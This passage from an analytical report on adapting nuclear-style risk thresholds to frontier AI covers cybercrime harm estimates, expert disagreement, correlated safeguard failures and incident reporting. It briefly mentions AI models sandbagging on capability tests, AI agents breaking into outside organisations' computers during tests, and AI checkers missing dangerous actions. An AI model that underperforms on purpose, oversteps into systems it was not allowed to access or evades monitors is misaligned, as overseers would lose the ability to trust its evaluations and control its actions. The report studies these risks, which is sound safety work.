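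Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a threshold from such models. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, then use their own assumptions about how much a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add. They conclude that to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what a public release would give them. This implies that a public release would cause about $67 billion of extra harm a year.

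The $500 billion figure has a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the extra harm changes in proportion, it would be between $13 billion and $133 billion, so a public release would exceed $1 billion either way. But that conclusion depends on the assumptions about what the model adds. The limit is also questionable, because California's $1 billion applies to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of attacks. Thousands of small frauds could exceed the limit without any catastrophe.

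The minimum threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose is a capability threshold. Extra safeguards would apply once a model completes the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, and they say this rule would stand even if the dollar estimates changed. To keep the decision from depending on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough to meet this requirement.

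For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any figure.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

A critic can object that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, and the wide disagreement about the worst outcomes supports that objection. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. If a government had set the limit at 10 per cent, AI development would have been within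 it by the median but not by the mean.

Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, give estimates of existential risk from AI that differ from specialists' by about a factor of ten, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In the same study, 241 language models answered the 2023 survey question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. These answers are much closer together than those of human experts, but the models learned from much of the same text, so they can easily share the same mistakes.

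Nuclear experts have also differed by factors of a thousand, but the specialists who disagreed about pipe breaks could at least examine cracked pipes and the physics of metal. The critic argues that for human extinction there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. A forecaster's good record on elections and wars is little help, because it doesn't show skill at judging an event unlike any before. A government that restricts or allows a technology based on such an estimate can't give the people affected a reason they could check.

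Supporters of quantification reply that others can audit the assumptions behind a number. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing their estimates will let experts find exactly where they disagree. The malware workshop did this on a small scale, tracing the gap between 38 and 70 per cent to a question about whether hacking puzzles resemble real attacks. Researchers could investigate that by giving people a model and measuring how much better they do at realistic tasks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that a numerical forecast is easier to prove wrong than a forecast of "significant" harm. If a model predicts that cybercrime losses will rise tenfold and they do not, its builders have to revise it.

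Capability thresholds don't avoid the problem either. A developer that adds safeguards when a model can complete an attack, but not when it can complete half of one, has made an unstated judgement about how much harm each capability would cause.

The reply is convincing for cybercrime, where each year's losses can be used to correct a bad estimate, but much weaker for extinction, where no result would come in time to correct one. Auditors also need access to the evidence. The calculation by Anterola and colleagues depends on how often criminals get past a developer's identity checks and monitoring, which only the developer can measure. They find that no existing body has the power to demand those records and enforce a limit shared by all developers.

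## Which nuclear practices carry over to AI danger thresholds?

Nuclear practices depend on conditions that reactors meet but AI systems may not. The table shows whether each practice carries over, and whether simply counting accident-free years does.

| Nuclear practice | What makes it work for reactors | Does AI meet the condition? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving a goal from tolerable harm | Analysts can list the main harms and trace how they happen | Partly for cybercrime, hardly at all for human extinction | Carries over with changes |
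| Comparing the mean with the limit | Losses are bounded | For cybercrime, but not for extinction | Carries over for bounded losses, otherwise fails |
| Structured elicitation with recorded reasons | Experts have relevant evidence to argue about | Mostly | Carries over |
| Reporting results under several pooling rules | Someone decides which result counts | Yes, if a regulator chooses in advance | Carries over |
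| Screening and bounding | Analysts know the upper end of the risk | For single scenarios, but not for the total | Carries over with changes |
| Defence in depth | Barriers rarely fail together | Not when the barriers are similar | Carries over with changes |
| Counting accident-free years | The system stays much the same | No | Fails for catastrophes |
| Updating from precursors | Plants must report their failures | Not yet | Carries over with changes |
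| Judging the added risk of a change | The baseline is stable and the total has a cap | No | Carries over with changes |

### Starting from tolerable harm

The NRC could translate its health objectives into a core damage figure because engineers know how a reactor can harm people and can specify most of the ways this might happen. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can do the same for advanced AI, which people use for many purposes in open-ended settings. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond the Triplet* that PRA suits hazards whose kinds of harm analysts can list, whereas AI's most important harms may build up gradually and be hard to name in advance.

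A government could still adopt a health objective without a substitute like the core damage figure. If it applied the NRC's prompt-death objective to AI, the limit would be an increase of 5 in 10 million in the average person's annual risk of death. The nuclear objective covers people within a mile of a plant, but AI could affect all of the world's roughly 8 billion people, so the limit would allow an expected 4,000 deaths a year.

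It would also limit the annual probability of human extinction to 5 in 10 million, because an event that kills everyone gives each person the same risk. AI researchers' median answer of 5 per cent in the 2023 survey, spread evenly over a century, comes to about 5 in 10,000 per year, a thousand times the limit. (The comparison is rough, since the survey question also covered a permanent loss of human power.)

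Many people would want a stricter limit on extinction than on 4,000 separate deaths. The Netherlands has a rule of this kind for nuclear accidents. According to Gordon and colleagues, the frequency of an accident that kills n people off the site must not exceed 0.001/n² per year when n is above 10. Applied to AI, the formula gives these limits:

| Deaths in one event | Highest frequency allowed per year |
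|---|---|
| 50 | 4 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 8 billion | About 1 in 64 billion trillion |

No evidence could show that a frequency is as low as the last figure, so the formula would in effect ban any technology that could conceivably kill everyone. A government that doesn't want such a ban has to set its limit on extinction separately, as a political choice.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends separate limits for different dangers in a proposed single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. For example, the project's board might tolerate less risk of irreversibly losing control of the AI than of letting power become too concentrated. The proposal follows the NRC's example and describes the core damage figure of 1 in 10,000 as a requirement for reactor designs, although the NRC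 treats it as a benchmark. It also concedes that developers can't yet make a full safety case for AI models much more advanced than today's. A board could therefore set the limits before anyone could show that a model met them.

### Bounded losses and the mean

The cost-benefit argument for using the mean compares it with C/L, the yearly cost of a safety measure divided by the loss it prevents. This works for cybercrime, where the losses are sums of money. Regulators might disagree about whether an attack costs $1 million or $10 million, but that changes the threshold by only a factor of ten.

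Suppose instead that a measure costs $10 billion a year and would completely prevent extinction by AI. If the regulator values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, L is $80 quadrillion and the threshold is about 1 in 8 million per year. If the regulator also counts future generations, and collectively gives them a thousand times the weight of people alive now, the threshold falls to about 1 in 8 billion. There is no obvious limit to how far it could fall, since nobody knows how many people might live in the future. The decision then depends more on how much weight the regulator gives future people than on any estimate of the danger.

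The mean still summarises the probability of extinction, but it no longer tells the regulator how much to spend.

### What experts can add

Structured elicitation needs experts with relevant knowledge, and they are scarce for AI. Participants at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues said that very few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Some suggested using professional forecasters or simulating experts with AI models. Simulating experts would be circular, because it would use AI models to assess the danger of systems built in much the same way.

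Recording the experts' reasons is even more useful for AI than for pipes, because AI changes faster. Suppose a panel gives a low estimate because it thinks a model can't keep an attack going for more than an hour. If a later model can keep one going for a day, the developer knows the estimate is out of date and which part to revise.

Analysts can also score experts' predictions about cybercrime. Before a study that compares people working with and without an AI model, each expert could predict how much the model will help. The results might arrive within months, and Cooke's method could then weight the experts by how well they predicted them. Extinction has no comparable test questions, not even an equivalent of the smaller earthquakes that seismologists can use to test themselves.

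Reporting results under several pooling rules requires only arithmetic, so AI analysts can adopt the practice unchanged. To avoid the pipe-break study's problem, an AI regulator should name which rule will decide before the experts give their estimates.

Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing different risk models in a similar way. Weather forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well, but AI analysts can't do this for catastrophes, because none have happened. Using several models can still help if they all support the same action. Suppose the extra harm from a release is $2 billion a year under one model and $40 billion under another, and under both, identity checks would prevent more of it than monitoring would. The developer should start with identity checks whichever model is right. But if the limit is $10 billion a year, the release is acceptable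 only under the first model.

### An upper bound on part of the risk

An upper bound can settle some AI questions without a precise estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 criminal groups would use a model, each could carry out at most 10 successful attacks a year, and no attack could cost its victims more than $50,000. Total losses then can't exceed $500 million a year. If the limit is $1 billion a year, the regulator doesn't need to know how often attacks succeed.

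Each of the three figures has to be a real maximum, though. If the model enables a new kind of attack that spreads from one company to another, the limit of $50,000 per attack no longer holds.

Tests can support an upper bound on what a model can do only if they bring out its full ability. Touzet and colleagues warn that future models might "sandbag", or deliberately do worse on tests than they could. A low score would then be a poor upper bound.

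Bounding the total risk is much harder, because analysts would have to cover every serious scenario. Participants in the workshop thought that many current risk models give only lower bounds, since they include just part of what could go wrong. A lower bound may be good enough for choosing between safeguards, but it can't show that a system's risk is below a limit.

### Safeguards that fail together

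AI developers increasingly describe their approach as defence in depth. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, check its answers with another model, and monitor its users. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the protection from such layers depends on whether they fail independently. If ten layers each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if the layers always fail together. If the layers are otherwise independent, even a 1 per cent chance that something defeats all ten at once raises the chance of total failure to about 1 in 100.

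Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and seven conditions that might make the techniques fail, such as a sudden jump in the AI's abilities or developers refusing to accept the cost or loss of performance that safety requires. They tentatively conclude that many of the techniques would fail under the same conditions. Their analysis is theoretical, so it identifies possible shared causes but doesn't establish how often the techniques would fail together.

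Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two AI checkers each missed 10.5 per cent of dangerous actions, and that 5.2 per cent were missed by both. Adding the second checker therefore only halved the number of misses. If the checkers had failed independently, both would have missed just 1.1 per cent, a reduction of about nine-tenths. AI developers can reduce this problem as nuclear engineers do, by using different types of safeguard.

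Developers could also borrow reliability targets for individual safeguards. Gordon and colleagues report that Canada, India and Romania want nuclear safety systems to fail on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. A developer can test software far more often than a plant can test an emergency pump. By the rule used earlier for simulated pipes, about 3,000 tests without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that a safeguard meets this target.

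The tests have to resemble real use, however, and an AI safeguard, unlike a pump, faces people trying to defeat it. If a safeguard fails on 1 attempt in 1,000 and a criminal can make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent. The target for an AI safeguard therefore has to depend on how many attempts a user can make before the developer blocks them.

Nuclear regulators also require what Touzet and colleagues call deterministic safety analysis, in which engineers assume that a particular accident happens and check whether the plant survives. For example, they might assume that a large pipe breaks and the most important piece of backup equipment fails at the same time. The plant passes if its fuel stays below a set temperature.

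AI developers produce a model by training it, so they have no blueprint from which to work out what it will do in a given situation. They can give firmer guarantees about some things around the model, such as whether the computer running it has a network connection. Defence in depth is most convincing when at least one layer has such a guarantee and doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

### Five thousand years without a failure

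With no failures in T system-years, the Jeffreys estimate of the mean failure frequency is 0.5/T per year. Showing a mean of 1 in 10,000 per year therefore takes 5,000 system-years without a failure, which a fleet of a hundred reactors accumulates in 50 years. For AI, the time needed depends on what counts as a system.

Suppose a million copies of a model run for a year without causing a catastrophe, and the developer replaced the model with a new version halfway through:

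| What the analyst counts | Experience | Jeffreys estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy | 1 million copy-years | 5 in 10 million per copy-year |
| All the copies together, including both versions | 1 year | 1 in 2 per year |
| All the copies of the new version | Half a year | 1 per year |

A limit on AI catastrophes should apply to all copies of a system together. A million copies that cause an expected 0.5 catastrophes a year in total, the same as in the second row, would each have a frequency 200 times lower than the goal of 1 in 10,000. An analyst who assessed each copy separately could report that the system beats the goal, even though the public would be no safer.

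None of these estimates is a realistic forecast. They show how little one quiet year can prove.

Counting copies also exaggerates the evidence when all of them share a flaw. A million copies running for one year do provide a million years of varied experience with failures that depend on what one user asks. But when a failure depends on a rare outside event, such as a war or a new kind of attack on the model, all the copies go through the same year of events. If the event happens once in 20 years, that year will probably provide no evidence about how the model handles it.

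New versions make the problem worse. A new model may be able to do harm that its predecessor could not, so if developers pool the records of successive models, as nuclear analysts pool those of different plants, the new model may look safer than it is.

An analyst could compromise by giving older models less weight. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and the analyst counts each model's experience at half the weight of its successor's. The weighted experience is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 years and so on, which never exceeds one year. The estimated frequency of catastrophe therefore never falls below 1 in 2 per year, however long the developer goes without one.

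With a weight of 90 per cent, the total approaches five years and the estimate approaches 1 in 10 per year. For the total to reach 5,000 system-years, each model's experience would need 99.99 per cent of the weight given to its successor's, and the record would still take thousands of years to build up. Wisakanto and colleagues conclude that standard calculations of the average time between failures are not enough for systems that change in this way.

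Analysts can estimate how often minor failures happen, such as wrong medical advice, by counting them, because a new model may produce thousands of examples within days. This doesn't work for catastrophes, because analysts would need a long record and the system changes before they can collect one.

### AI incidents as precursors

In 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into outside organisations' computers during tests. These incidents resemble nuclear precursors because some barriers failed but no catastrophe followed.

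To use AI incidents as the NRC uses plant failures, an analyst would have to estimate the probability that each would become a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that developers report five incidents in a year and none becomes a catastrophe. The Jeffreys method for proportions gives a probability of 0.5/6, or about 8 per cent per incident. Multiplying by five incidents a year gives about 0.4 catastrophes a year, close to the estimate from counting one year without a catastrophe. As with leaking pipes, the incidents lower the estimate only if there are other reasons to think they would rarely get worse, and AI researchers have few such reasons.

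The reports are also less complete than those nuclear plants must file with the NRC. Jackson and colleagues say that near misses involving AI are poorly documented, that developers tend to publicise successes over failures, and that records of cyberattacks often leave out AI's role. A rise in reported incidents may also be hard to interpret, because a doubling could mean that the systems have become more dangerous or that developers have run twice as many tests.

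A regulator could fix much of this by requiring developers to report near misses along with the amount of testing and use during which they occurred. Until then, incidents are more useful for finding weak safeguards than for estimating frequencies, because a developer can repair the gap through which an agent escaped without knowing how likely such an escape was.

### Added risk and moving baselines

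The NRC judges a change to a plant by the risk it adds, but also considers the plant's total risk. Most plants change little from year to year, so engineers can compare the risk before and after a change. Some European transport rules make a simpler comparison by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Some AI developers use their competitors' models as the baseline.

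*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that this could let each company behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to do the same. It also recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms. A 5 per cent increase in heart attack deaths would be far worse than a 5 per cent increase in shark attack deaths.

A fixed starting date would stop the baseline from rising with each release. For example, a regulator could judge every new model against the level of cybercrime in a chosen year. But as more criminals use AI, researchers will find it harder to tell what those criminals could have done without it, and may need experiments in which some people work without AI.

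A limit on each release also isn't enough. A reactor mainly endangers the people around it, who may live near only one plant, whereas every widely available AI model can affect the same public. Suppose 20 developers each release five models a year, and each model adds 1 in a million to the annual probability of a catastrophe. Each release looks negligible, but if all the models stay in use, they add 1 in 10,000 after one year and 1 in 1,000 after ten. For AI, the NRC's method therefore needs a cap on the total risk from all developers, and someone would have to divide it among them.

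### When someone is trying to cause the accident

Nuclear analysts usually leave deliberate attack out of a PRA, and the NRC's reactor safety goals do not cover sabotage. Separate security rules require operators to defend their plants against a specified kind of attack. An AI threshold can't leave out deliberate attack, because misuse by criminals or terrorists is one of the main dangers.

Misuse doesn't fit the Poisson model of accident frequencies, because people attack more often when attacks become easier, and many people can copy a successful method within days.

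Attackers also choose where to strike. Suppose a system has three entrances. The defences at two of them fail on 1 attempt in 1,000, and those at the third fail on 1 in 10. Events that hit the entrances at random get through 3.4 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows the defences chooses the weakest entrance and gets through 10 per cent of the time. Strengthening either of the other two would slightly lower the rate for random events but wouldn't hinder the attacker.

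Risk models of AI misuse also have to account for correlations between their inputs. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat the inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each has either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of success, depending on how capable the AI system is at that step. If the two cases are equally likely and the system's ability varies independently from step to step, the whole attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If its ability is the same at every step, the figure is about 30 per cent.

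Nuclear analysts make the same kind of correction for identical pumps. The correction is harder for AI because ten inputs can form 45 pairs, and analysts have little data on how the inputs in any pair are related.

Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other, so an estimate can become outdated even if the AI model doesn't change. Analysts could rebuild their risk models frequently, or simulate attackers and defenders responding to each other. Workshop participants doubted there were enough people and money to keep up.

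Some accidents without a human attacker raise the same difficulty. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an advanced AI system might discover and exploit ways to fail that its designers never considered. Analysts estimating the danger from such a system would have to treat it more like an intruder than like a faulty pump, which doesn't look for a way around a closed valve.

### Would a number give false assurance?

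Supporters of numerical limits can point out that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies already set a tolerance for risk, often implicitly through their policies and practices. A published number would let outsiders challenge that tolerance.

Supporters can also point to WASH-1400. Its overall risk figures proved unreliable, but the study still showed that small leaks and human errors deserved more attention. An AI risk model might likewise reveal a neglected danger even if nobody trusted its estimate of total risk.

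Troxell and colleagues worry that calling a danger a "risk" encourages long analyses while the danger remains, and can put the burden of proof on those who think it unacceptable. They add that insisting on numbers can hide what is at stake when the possible harms are poorly understood. A company that sets up a risk team may also look careful without becoming safer.

Nuclear history supports this worry too, since the NRC publicised WASH-1400's reassuring figures before it stopped relying on them. An AI developer that announced a similar number would have much less evidence for it than the NRC had.

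The danger of false assurance is greatest when a regulator can approve a release on a low risk estimate alone. An estimate that leaves out unknown scenarios tends to be too low, so a result below the limit is weak evidence of safety. A result above the limit is more informative, because adding the missing scenarios would only raise it. A regulator could therefore block a release if the estimate is above the limit, but require more than a low estimate to approve one, including tests of the model's abilities and evidence that its safeguards work together.

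This rule would sometimes block a safe model because the analysts had used pessimistic inputs. The developer could respond with better evidence, as nuclear plant owners did when they thought their fire risk estimates were too high. The rule would also give developers a strong reason to keep their own estimates low, so someone else would have to produce or check them.
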